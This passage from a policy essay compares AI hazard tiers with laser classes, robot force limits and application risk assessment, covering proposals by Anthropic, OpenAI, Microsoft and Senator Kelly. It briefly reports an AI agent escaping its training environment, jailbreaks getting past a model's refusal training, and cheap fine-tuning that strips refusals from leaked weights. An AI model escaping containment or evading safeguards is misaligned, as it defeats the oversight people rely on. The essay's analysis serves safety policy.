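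Class 1C, a newer class, is for lasers that treat skin, including some cosmetic devices for home use. They may emit far more light than Class 1 allows, but only while they touch the skin, which a contact switch can ensure. Schulmeister stresses that a maker may use the class only if a separate standard for that type of product defines the necessary engineering safeguards, so a promise that the device is safe when people use it correctly would not be enough.

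### Guard doors and household electronics

Other product standards also require more protection for more energy. Some machines have motorised guard doors, which can trap an arm. ISO 14120, the standard for guards, limits the force of such a door to 75 newtons, roughly the weight of a 7.5 kg object, and its kinetic energy to 4 joules. If the door detects an obstruction and automatically reopens, the limits rise to 150 newtons and 10 joules. A 10 kg door can then move at up to 1.4 metres per second instead of 0.9.

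IEC 62368-1, which covers computers, televisions and similar equipment, sorts energy sources into three classes. A class 1 source may be noticeable but does not hurt. A class 2 source can hurt but is unlikely to injure, and a class 3 source can injure. For direct current, class 2 begins above 60 volts and class 3 above 120 volts. Ordinary users may touch a class 1 source. They need at least one safeguard between them and a class 2 source, and two safeguards (or a single reinforced one) between them and a class 3 source, so that one broken part does not expose them. Skilled repairers may work with fewer safeguards. The designer classifies each source separately, so a laptop charger can have a class 3 voltage inside and a harmless surface temperature outside.

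### Proposals for AI classes

Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels (ASLs), from September 2023, remain the best-known attempt at a hazard scale for AI. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that did not yet add much to what people could find with a search engine, and Anthropic put its own models at the time in this class. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic would not release an ASL-3 model if expert red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

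A government scale would apply to Anthropic's competitors too. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed one on November 17, 2026, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. His plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies jointly define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would check the safeguards from inside the companies. The framework is modeled on the hazard categories of American nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of laboratories, and it does not mention lasers.

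The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a December 4, 2026 proposal from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, also bases its requirements on how dangerous an AI system is. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The laser standard bans no class of laser, so a company can build one as powerful as it likes if it keeps people away from the beam.

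### The case for a common scale

The main argument for a scale is that other rules need one to refer to. Kelly complains that AI has "no common measuring stick" and claims that nothing else works without one. Until regulators agree on what counts as a dangerous model, they cannot set requirements for one, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts are less certain about who is liable when something goes wrong. Kelly considers it unacceptable for a few companies to write their own rules, since they too often act for their own profit.

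A laser's class saves buyers and inspectors a lot of work. A factory manager who buys a Class 1 distance sensor doesn't need to know its wavelength or measure its beam. In 2014 the laser standard adopted newer exposure limits, while the European law protecting workers still used the older ones. Schulmeister wrote that checking every sensor, 3D camera and small projector against the older limits would take an "extreme and therefore unrealistic" effort, and hoped inspectors would go on treating the lowest classes as safe. A hospital or bank that uses an AI model is in a similar position to the factory manager, and is even less able to do the testing itself.

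A common scale would also let people compare products from different companies. European countries use the text of the international laser standard, and American regulators accepted classifications under its previous edition, so one classification could serve in both markets. AI has no such scale. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, but Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and Google defines its cyber threshold differently. A buyer who wants to know whether rival models are as dangerous as Astra has to read several long documents and still won't find a definite answer.

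Supporters also want developers to prepare in advance. A company that knows what the next level requires can start improving its security before it has a model that needs it. Anthropic's original promise to pause gave it a commercial reason to do this. If every developer were in the same position, none would lose ground by being careful, which would answer Anthropic's later objection that a developer acting alone would fall behind.

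These are good arguments, and the strongest is probably the one about competitors, because it explains why a scale that failed as one company's promise might succeed as law. The argument about preparation is weaker than it looks, because a scale gives developers time to prepare only if they can see the next level coming. A laser's designer chooses its power and so knows its class before it is built, but an AI developer finds out much later what a model can do. Astra was already in development when OpenAI realized that it might be Critical.

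### Are levels the wrong shape for AI?

Anthropic gave up its levels partly because capability thresholds do not fall into natural groups. Laser power doesn't either. It increases smoothly, and a committee set the boundary of the top class at 500 mW. Boundaries drawn this way can still be useful, as long as everyone uses the same ones and products just below a boundary are not much more dangerous than their label suggests.

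A bigger problem is that AI poses several dangers at once. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report, notes that frontier AI can serve many purposes, unlike a conventional tool. A model may be excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at virology. If it had a single class, its developer would have to either apply the strictest safeguards to everything or protect too little against one of the dangers. Lasers have a minor version of this problem. Some lamps use a laser to light up a phosphor, which gives off white light. Schulmeister notes that such a lamp can be in Class 1 as a laser product and in Risk Group 3, the highest group, under the separate standard for lamps.

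One workable solution, already used in the electronics standard, is to give each source of harm its own class. An AI model could have one grade for biological weapons, another for cyberattacks and a third for loss of control. OpenAI's framework has roughly this structure, and Anthropic moved towards it in October 2024, when it stopped assigning a whole model to a level. Kelly's framework names three dangers but leaves open whether each would have its own scale. Separate grades would be more informative than a single label such as "an ASL-3 model", though less catchy.

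The top of the scale is harder to set. The laser standard can leave Class 4 open-ended because engineers know how to protect people from stronger beams with thicker enclosures, better interlocks and more distance. The precautions for a ten-kilowatt laser are stronger versions of those for a ten-watt laser. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to protect people from much stronger AI models. If the highest AI class were also open-ended, developers would know that a model in it was dangerous but not which safeguards were enough. The Future of Life Institute's ban avoids this problem, but the dispute is then entirely about where the banned class begins.

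A hazard scale also has to be kept up to date. The scientific commission that recommends exposure limits for lasers revised them in 2013, and the new edition of the standard followed in 2014. The European standards body later let makers keep using the old edition until June 2019. Under the new limits, some pulsed lasers moved from Class 3B to Class 3R or Class 1, although the lasers themselves had not changed. A six-year changeover is tolerable for a technology with well-known effects. Anthropic, by contrast, issued four versions of its policy between February and July 2026. If the agencies take six months to publish Kelly's levels, they would probably have to start revising them soon afterwards.

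### What the class should describe

Proposals for AI levels tend to cite nuclear categories and biosafety levels together, but the two describe different things. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by the harm their radioactive material could do if it escaped and nothing held it back. Category 1, the most serious, is for harm that could reach well beyond the site. A facility can't move to a milder category by installing better filters, because the calculation leaves them out.

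A biosafety level describes a laboratory's equipment, its building and the way its staff work. Microbes have a separate ranking, by risk group, which helps a laboratory choose its level. Anthropic now uses "ASL" in a similar way.

A laser's class describes the finished product, including the housing. The steel-cutting laser in its cabinet is in Class 1, and so is a very weak laser with no cabinet.

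Suppose an AI model could give real help with a biological weapon, but its filters reliably block the dangerous answers. Under the nuclear method, the model would be in a high category that requires those filters, whereas the company might sell it as the equivalent of Class 1 under the laser method. Kelly's framework seems closer to the nuclear method, since it involves determining when a model becomes dangerous and then matching safeguards to the level. But it doesn't rule out lowering a model's level by adding filters, and companies would have a strong interest in reading it that way.

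### Filters as a housing

The laser method fits some of what AI companies do surprisingly well. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report of August 2026, describes five current practices:

- filtering dangerous material out of the training data;
- training the finished model further, for example to refuse;
- monitoring how people use it;
- controlling who has access;
- testing the model before release, to inform the decisions about release and safeguards.

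Monitoring and access control surround the model much as a cabinet surrounds a laser. Data filtering is more like choosing a weaker laser. Refusal training is somewhere in between. Testing helps a company decide which barriers to build, but is not itself a barrier.

Seen this way, one model can be behind several products. Ordinary ChatGPT customers get Astra with the full set of filters. OpenAI's small group of cybersecurity testers can use more of the model's capabilities, so their version would belong in a higher class, with stricter rules about who may use it. A scale that graded only the model itself would miss this difference, which matters to nearly everyone who comes into contact with the product.

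A housing for AI is harder to build well, however, because people search for gaps in it. A cabinet that contains a laser beam one day will generally contain it the next, but people who want a forbidden answer can rephrase the request many times and share the version that works. About one in twelve forbidden requests got past Astra's refusal training, and a laser cabinet that leaked that often would not qualify for Class 1. A fair test of Astra would have to measure what skilled attackers can get through all its layers of protection together, given weeks to try.

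Tools also make models hard to classify. A model that is harmless in a chat window may become dangerous when a user connects it to other software and lets it work for days. Similarly, a Class 1M laser is safe for the naked eye but can be hazardous when viewed through binoculars. An AI scale could borrow the M to mark models whose grade holds only under particular conditions. That would work for products whose developer controls the connections. For other products, the M would only be a warning, which machine designers, with good reason, rank below other safety measures.

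### Copied weights leave the housing behind

The comparison with an enclosed laser fails when someone copies the model's weights. Someone who steals a laser cutter gets one machine, still in its cabinet, and the owner notices that it is gone. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, and the thief can then make any number of further copies, which run without the company's monitoring or access controls and which the company cannot switch off.

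Leaks of this kind have already happened. In February 2023 Meta began giving researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models on request, and within about a week someone had posted them for anybody to download. The leak did little obvious damage because these early models were weak by present standards, but it permanently ended the restriction on access, the equivalent of the locked cabinet.

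Protection built into the weights stays with them when they are copied, though some of it is easy to remove. Later in 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusal training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 by training it a little further. Data filtering should be harder to undo, because whoever has the weights must teach the model something it never learned. Of the five practices that GovAI lists, a developer would therefore most want to rely on data filtering if the weights might escape.

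A Class 1 label on a strong AI product is therefore only as reliable as the security around its weights. The laser standard can count the cabinet when assigning a class because the cabinet stays with the laser unless someone takes it off. An AI scale would need two grades, one for the product as users meet it, with its filters working, and one for the bare weights after a competent person has spent some time and money removing the refusals. The first grade could determine who may use the product and for what, and the second how well the company must guard the weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already treat security and misuse filters as separate requirements, so this would not depart far from current practice.

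The grade for the bare weights matters most when a developer publishes them on purpose. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that these open-weight models create new concerns about uncontrolled harms, and it lists the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in regulation. Open release also has benefits, because researchers can study the model, and companies can adapt it and run it on their own computers without sending their data to anyone. With a good scale, a developer could publish a model whose bare weights are in the lowest class without a long argument about filters, because the model would be like a laser too weak to hurt anyone.

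The laser rules help less with stronger models. Companies sell bare laser modules for others to build into products, and STFC makes the company that assembles the final product responsible for its class. A business that builds a medical chatbot on an open-weight model could take on the same duty, and so could someone who retrains the model, just as a person who modifies a laser has to reclassify it. These rules work with people who want to sell a legal product, but a group that downloads the weights to make a weapon will not follow them.

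Even a grade assigned honestly can become outdated after release. A released model can become more capable as people find better ways to train it, prompt it and connect it to tools, whereas a newly published technique will not turn a 1 mW laser into a 500 mW one. A company that hosts its own model can respond by tightening the filters or moving the product to a higher class. Once the weights are public, the company can still change the label, but existing copies will work as before.

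## Second view: limit the source, as force-limited robots do

Limiting a hazard at its source is attractive mainly because a weak model remains weak when somebody copies its weights, even though the copy doesn't include the filters. In late 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all proposed limits on AI capabilities or on how fast AI may improve. Robot engineers have used source limits for about twenty years, and they can calculate how fast an arm may move without hurting the person it hits.

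### Contact without a fence

Power and force limiting lets a robot work near people by keeping the force and pressure of any contact below set limits. The limits first appeared in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016). ISO put them in an annex for guidance and noted that it expected the values to change. In 2025 it moved the material into ISO 10218-2, which applies the term "collaborative" to uses of a robot and no longer to the robot itself. Zanella and colleagues report that the limits in the new Annex M are the same as before. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU formally recognized the standard in September 2026, so manufacturers can now use it to show that they comply with European machinery law.

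A broad surface pressing on someone, such as a padded robot arm against a shoulder, usually reaches the force limit before the pressure limit. Pressure limits matter more for edges and points. A screwdriver in the robot's gripper, for example, concentrates a modest force on a few square millimetres of skin.

The limits also depend on whether the person can get away. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body, such as a hand between the gripper and a table, and keeps pressing on it. In transient contact, the arm bumps into someone who can move back, and the contact ends in less than half a second. The body tolerates a short load better, so the standard doubles the limits for transient contact everywhere except the skull, forehead and face. The basic limits come largely from tests in which volunteers reported when pressure began to hurt, so they are lower than the forces that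 cause injury.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

An engineer can set a robot's speed but not the force of a collision, which depends on the body as well as the robot. To relate force to speed, ISO treats the collision as two blocks with a spring between them. One block is the moving robot, with mass M. The other is the body part it hits, which has mass m and starts at rest. The spring is the flesh between them, with stiffness k.

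Suppose the robot arrives at speed v. The spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until for an instant both move at the same speed. Momentum stays the same throughout, so

common speed = Mv / (M + m).

At that instant the spring is at its shortest and presses hardest on both blocks. The two blocks together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had at the start, and the missing energy is in the spring:

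½Mv² − ½M²v² / (M + m) = ½μv², where μ = Mm / (M + m).

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy U = F²/2k. If F is the highest force the standard allows, the robot must not put more than this energy into the flesh, so

½μv² = F²/2k, which gives v = F / √(μk).

A robot may therefore move faster if it is lighter, or if the body part is softer or can take more force. M and v describe the robot, and the other three quantities describe the person.

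ISO's derivation assumes that no energy comes back as rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any rebound begins, so the limit is the same whether the arm then bounces off or stays in contact.

### A blow to the chest

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons in quasi-static contact and twice that, 280 newtons, in transient contact. It assigns the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. ISO estimates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its load, so a robot with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an estimated effective mass of 12 kg.

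The most energy the chest may absorb is

280² / (2 × 25,000) = 1.57 joules,

or about 1.6 J, which is roughly what an apple has after falling one metre. The reduced mass is 12 × 40 / 52 = 9.23 kg, and the highest permitted speed is

280 / √(9.23 × 25,000) = 0.58 metres per second,

less than half of normal walking pace. At that speed the model has the chest giving way by about 11 mm.

If a wall behind the person stops them from moving back, the lower force limit applies and all the robot's energy goes into the chest. The reduced mass is then the robot's 12 kg. The speed limit drops to 140 / √(12 × 25,000) = 0.26 metres per second, and the energy drops to 0.39 joules, a quarter of what it was.

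A heavier robot has to move more slowly, though not in proportion to its weight:

| Effective mass of the robot | Highest speed for a transient blow to the chest | Robot's kinetic energy at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 1.06 m/s | 1.7 J |
| 6 kg | 0.78 m/s | 1.8 J |
| 12 kg | 0.58 m/s | 2.0 J |
| 24 kg | 0.46 m/s | 2.5 J |
| 100 kg | 0.33 m/s | 5.5 J |

In every row the chest absorbs the same 1.57 joules. However heavy the robot, the formula's speed limit never falls below 0.28 metres per second, because the person moves away with the arm. The energy that the chest does not absorb remains kinetic energy. Zanella and colleagues point out that a heavy robot can therefore shove or accelerate someone after the impact, which the peak force does not capture. The formula limits the energy that the person's body absorbs, and a heavy robot can meet that limit while carrying several times as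 much.

### What the assumptions cost

The formula is exact, but its inputs are rough. A robot's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the blow, much as a door is easy to push at the handle and hard to push near the hinge. ISO uses half the moving mass as its estimate, regardless of posture or direction. This is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be, but in some postures it is too low, and the robot can then hit harder than the limits are meant to allow.

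Zanella and colleagues also find a gap in how ISO treats trapped body parts. The specification lowers the permitted force but still calculates as if the person could move back, so engineers who follow it exactly may protect people least when they are trapped and most need protection. This matters little for a chest, which is heavy and moves slowly anyway, but a lot for a forearm, which has an effective mass of 2 kg. If a 12 kg robot pins that forearm against a table, ISO's method allows √(14/2), or about 2.6, times the speed that a calculation for a trapped arm would allow, and seven times the energy.

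To see what cautious assumptions cost, Zanella and colleagues simulated a Franka Emika Panda, a light research and factory arm, in positions across its workspace. They calculated its permitted speed in 20 directions at each one. These are the averages:

| Body part | Mass calculated for each posture, no trapping | ISO's fixed mass, no trapping | ISO's fixed mass, trapping possible |
|---|---|---|---|
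| Hands and fingers | 2.2 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Abdomen | 1.7 m/s | 0.99 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.7 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

A robot that cannot detect which part of a person it might hit must always move slowly enough to be safe if it hits the face, which means 0.10 metres per second. With good sensors and no risk of trapping anyone, it could move more than ten times as fast. Most factories do without such sensors because the technology is immature and small firms prefer something simple and cheap. A single cap on AI would have a similar drawback. The developer of a general-purpose model has even less information about its users than the robot has about the people nearby, so a cap that is safe for the worst user will be too strict for nearly everyone else.

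Some researchers build the limit into the robot's control software as a "virtual energy tank", which holds all the energy the controller can use to move the robot. In the simplest version, if the tank starts with less energy than would cause harm, the controller cannot deliver a harmful amount, even while it is learning by trial and error. But this depends on someone choosing the right starting amount. Zanella and colleagues warn that an overfull tank never runs low, so it satisfies a mathematical proof but does little for safety. They also report that an energy limit alone does not prevent a sudden, hazardous jerk, so designers also limit power, the rate at which energy flows.

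### Caps on the robot itself

The 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1 had a simpler rule. It let a robot work alongside people if the robot met one of a few fixed limits, such as a maximum power of 80 watts or a maximum static force of 150 newtons, both at the end of the arm. A buyer could check such a limit without knowing how much force a human body can tolerate.

The 150-newton cap had the drawback of treating every contact alike. It was more than twice the 65 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 later allowed for quasi-static contact with the face, but only about a third of the 440 newtons allowed for a brief knock on the thigh. Sami Haddadin, Alin Albu-Schäffer and Gerd Hirzinger at the German Aerospace Center ran crash tests with dummies and argued that the caps restricted robots unnecessarily. The 2011 edition of the standard dropped the figures and left the limits to a risk assessment. ISO/TS 15066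 followed in 2016 with limits for each part of the body.

In 2025, ISO 10218-1 brought back a fixed cap, this time to help decide how dependable a robot's safety controls must be. A robot is in Class I if its arm has a mass of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Every other industrial robot is in Class II. (These classes are unrelated to the laser classes.) IBF Solutions explains that Class I is for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, so their safety controls can be less dependable. Those controls usually need only performance level b, on a scale from a to e, while the default for a protective stop in a robot installation is d.

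Even if all 10 kg moved at full speed, a Class I robot would have only ½ × 10 × 0.25² = 0.31 joules of kinetic energy, a fifth of what the chest may absorb in a brief knock. It could still hurt someone, because its top speed of 0.25 metres per second is above the limit of 0.15 to 0.22 that Zanella and colleagues calculate for a blow to the face from an arm of similar weight. A standard of "no significant hazard" can therefore permit some pain.

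Class I is optional for robot makers, and IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to be in Class II. Makers who accept the Class I cap face lighter requirements. The AI equivalent would be to exempt weak models from most of the rules, which is much easier to agree on than a ceiling for the strongest models.

### The case for capping capability

People who want a ceiling on capability can point to OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra, which showed how badly guards do under attack. If a robot's sensors fail, a light, slow arm still has little momentum. Similarly, a model that never had the ability to design a virus cannot help a terrorist design one when its filters fail.

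Many robots that use power and force limiting are fairly strong machines that software holds to a low speed. For these robots, ISO stresses how much depends on the integrity of the safety controls. A powerful AI model trained to hold back is in the same position, except that its training is far less dependable than a safety-rated speed controller. The best argument for a source limit therefore applies to abilities a model does not have, and much less to abilities it has learned not to use.

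A cap also covers harms that nobody has listed, which was Haddon's point about reducing energy. This coverage matters more for AI than for machinery because a frontier model has many uses and may act as an agent in ways its developer did not foresee.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of November 30, 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, says that people should stay in control and gives this as the reason both to build AI and to limit it. The two write that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues exactly the goals its makers intended, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, keeping AI away from criminals and training it better will not remove the need for a limit. The energy tank has a similar advantage over other ways of controlling a robot, because its limit holds no matter what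 the controller has learned.

With Astra, OpenAI had to strengthen its security in a hurry. A company that had to stop at an agreed ceiling could finish its safeguards before continuing. Governments and companies can also raise a ceiling later if it turns out to be too low, but they cannot recall a model whose weights are public.

I find the argument from failing guards the most convincing of these, and it is hardest to apply.

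An engineer can choose a robot arm's weight and speed separately, but an AI model's abilities tend to develop together. Training that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at hacking. Anyone who wants to cap capability has to decide whether to limit all of a model's abilities, only the most dangerous ones, or the rate at which they grow.

### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Amodei propose

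Altman and Brockman would limit the overall capability of superintelligence relative to people, and would allow the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before moving past each threshold. Where the first threshold is set should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure.

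This has much the same form as the robot formula, in which three of the five quantities describe the person. Just as a robot may hit a thigh harder than a face, OpenAI would let AI become more capable as people become better able to watch over it. But the formula produces a speed, while OpenAI has not said where its first limit should be. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the forecasting group AI Futures Project consider a simple version in which developers would train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They conclude that it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could game the score.

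Amodei is more concerned with speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The second essay, at the end of November, turned this into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes them:

- a risk assessment whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use, as well as before release;
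- mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training;
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like that of employees;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve the next one;
- capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security.

The last of these comes close to OpenAI's proposal. The most original is the waiting period, which addresses recursive self-improvement. Amodei does not want to ban all use of AI in AI research, since companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and do other dull jobs. The danger is in the extreme case, where a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. The law would initially set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen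 it substantially.

Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security teams may use the model during the wait. The company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

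If each generation of models had to wait 14 days before working on the next, there could be at most 26 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would allow at most six, and a 90-day wait four. Even a 14-day wait would therefore prevent the most extreme loop, in which a new model starts on its successor within hours. At today's slower pace, it would add two weeks or less to each generation, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

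The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control, in which case six waits of 14 days would gain humanity 84 days. The number of generations is a guess, but the criticism applies fairly to any limit on pace alone, because such a limit delays a dangerous level of capability without ruling it out. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, draws the same contrast more kindly, with Amodei concerned about how fast AI advances and Altman and Brockman about how much smarter than people it should be. Robot designers found that they needed limits on both energy and power, and AI policy may likewise need limits on both capability and pace.

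Microsoft's proposal comes closest to banning particular abilities. The company's president, Brad Smith, describes a race without rules, and *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists five steps for American lawmakers, the first being legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the plan, officials could halt frontier releases by mid-2027 and companies could not build AI designed to break encryption.

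Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) is more cautious than these accounts suggest. It has a chapter on legal limits, but its executive summary calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. It is firmer about AI that does AI research. It recommends that governments set limits that tighten as these systems become more autonomous and capable, while leaving room for research that people direct with AI's help. It also recommends that legislators create powers in advance, so that officials can start by demanding information and tests, then restrict access to computing power if necessary.

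A ban on one ability leaves a model more useful than a general cap would, because a model that cannot break encryption can still write software and plan holidays. But the ban is hard to define. Cryptographers look for weaknesses in codes in order to repair them, and a model that is very good at mathematics may be able to break a code even if nobody designed it to. A rule based on what developers intend would not cover that model, and extending the rule to anything a model can do might forbid the mathematics as well.

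### Competitors and shared limits

A manufacturer that deliberately limits a robot's strength can still sell it, because customers want a robot that needs no fence. Without a fence, the robot takes up less floor space, and a worker can hand it a part without stopping the line. Zanella and colleagues cite research in which people and robots working together finished a job in as little as half the time people needed alone. A customer who has to lift car doors can still buy a big robot and a fence.

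A frontier AI company gets much less from holding back. Small, cheap models sell, but frontier companies compete mainly on what their models can do, and a customer who finds one too weak will go to a rival. The companies' own behavior supports this objection. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's 14 days are far short of the 60 to 90 that its chief executive recommends. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Even the six-week delay was a significant setback by Amodei's reckoning, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

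Supporters of a cap reply that it must apply to everyone. OpenAI argues that careful companies would otherwise fall behind, and Amodei and Microsoft want legislation for the same reason. Smith says the industry has built a system that nobody inside it controls. A shared limit would bind rivals equally, as machinery law does.

The reply is good but incomplete. A cap on all developers would remove the careful company's disadvantage, but it would also delay whatever good the stronger models would have done for everyone else. It would also affect companies unequally, because those below the cap could keep improving until they reached it, and the leader would lose its lead. A company can therefore sincerely want a shared cap and still have a strong reason not to be the first to accept one.

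Häggström rejects this reasoning on moral grounds, arguing that a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) offers a historical argument for going first. It compares fifty older mechanisms for control and accountability and finds that almost every one began as one rule, adopted by one party that did not wait for the rest. McKee suggests, among other things, that a company publish two figures, the time it takes to build a system and the time it takes to check it. Publishing them takes little effort, and a competitor can do the same within a week. A company that stops at a cap while others pass it gives up much more, so the history better supports small first steps than a cap adopted by one company.

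Amodei relies on a similar mechanism, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a good practice, some people choose to work there because of it and tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism works best for a company in the lead, though, and a company that caps its own models will soon lose that lead.

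The hardest part is deciding how widely a cap must be shared. Amodei opposes a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A cap on American companies alone could use up that lead within a year, and Congress would then have to raise the cap or accept that the strongest models were Chinese.

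## Third view: judge the application and argue the case for its safety

A cap on force or capability applies to every use of a robot or model, so nobody has to assess the specific application. The committees that write robot standards now require this assessment, and some people in AI want the same for models. They would judge each use separately and have the developer argue that it is safe, instead of working through a list of controls written years earlier.

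### A safe robot holding a knife

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 discourages the word "cobot" (collaborative robot), which manufacturers have long used to sell light, slow arms. The word suggests that a factory can put one next to a worker without further precautions. Van der Hoeven (2025) reports in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the American version refers to a "collaborative application" instead, because collaboration depends on what people do with the robot.

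Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots, who chaired the committee behind ISO/TS 15066, explained the reason at a 2016 conference using the example of a robot that keeps within every force limit but handles a knife. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016) gives her answer to whether this is an acceptable collaborative application: "No. It should be properly guarded."

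The arithmetic is short. For a trapped hand, as for a chest, ISO/TS 15066 allows a force of 140 newtons. Pressure is force divided by area, so a blunt surface of one square centimetre, about the size of a fingertip, presses with

140 N / 1 cm² = 140 N/cm².

A point of one square millimetre has a hundredth of that area, and the same force gives

140 N / 0.01 cm² = 14,000 N/cm².

The pressure limits for trapped body parts run from about 110 to 300 N/cm². The pressure from the blunt surface falls within that range, so it would be too high for some parts of the body. The pressure from the point is more than forty times the highest limit. An engineer would have to limit the force to 3 newtons, roughly the weight of two apples, to keep the pressure below 300 N/cm². A sharp edge touches an even smaller area, and a knife pressed too lightly to cut skin will not cut much else. The engineer therefore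 has to cover the blade or keep people away from it.

An inspector who examined only the arm would have found nothing wrong, because the arm's maker usually sells just an arm and a controller, and somebody else adds the knife. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that a robot application includes the tool at the end of the arm, the objects it handles, the program for the task and the intended use. A safeguarded application is called a "robot cell", even if it has no fence, since scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions may be enough.

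The new edition spells out much of this, which earlier editions implied. Part 2, on applications and cells, grew from 72 pages to 223. Its requirements apply to whoever puts the cell together, including factories that buy the parts and do the work themselves. Nelson Shea warns that these factories may not realize this.

### How engineers assess an application

Take a robot that slits open cardboard boxes in a warehouse. Its risk assessment follows the general method of ISO 12100, applied to one task at a time:

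1. List the tasks. Besides opening boxes, somebody has to load them, clear jams, change blades and sweep up.
2. List the people. The trained operator is one, but so are the night cleaner, the temporary worker and the visitor who wanders over for a look.
3. List the tools and objects. The blade is the obvious hazard, but a heavy box can slip out of the gripper.
4. List the misuse that a sensible person would expect. A worker in a hurry may reach in to free a flap while the robot is running, or tape over a sensor that keeps stopping the line.
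5. Estimate the risk of each combination, from how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is and whether they could get out of the way.
6. Reduce the risks that are too high, starting with the design, then adding guards, then warnings.
7. Assess the cell again with the new measures in place, and repeat until the remaining risk is acceptable.

At the sixth step, the engineer might first ask whether the robot could peel off the tape instead of cutting it. If it has to cut, a good second choice would be a blade that comes out only when the tool is pressed against a box, perhaps with a light curtain around the station. The seventh step matters because safeguards can create new hazards. For example, a spring-loaded hood over the blade may pinch fingers.

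Similar ratings determine how dependable a safety function must be. Under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, a hazard that could cause serious injury requires performance level c if people are rarely exposed to it and can usually avoid it. If they are often exposed and can hardly avoid it, the standard requires level e, the highest.

The method produces a definite requirement, but people supply the ratings, and two competent engineers may disagree about whether a worker could pull a hand away in time. A factory also has to repeat much of the assessment for every new job, such as when it moves its box-opening robot to a packing line.

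### The same model in different applications

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the equivalent argument about AI in March 2024. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without first specifying where and how people will use it.

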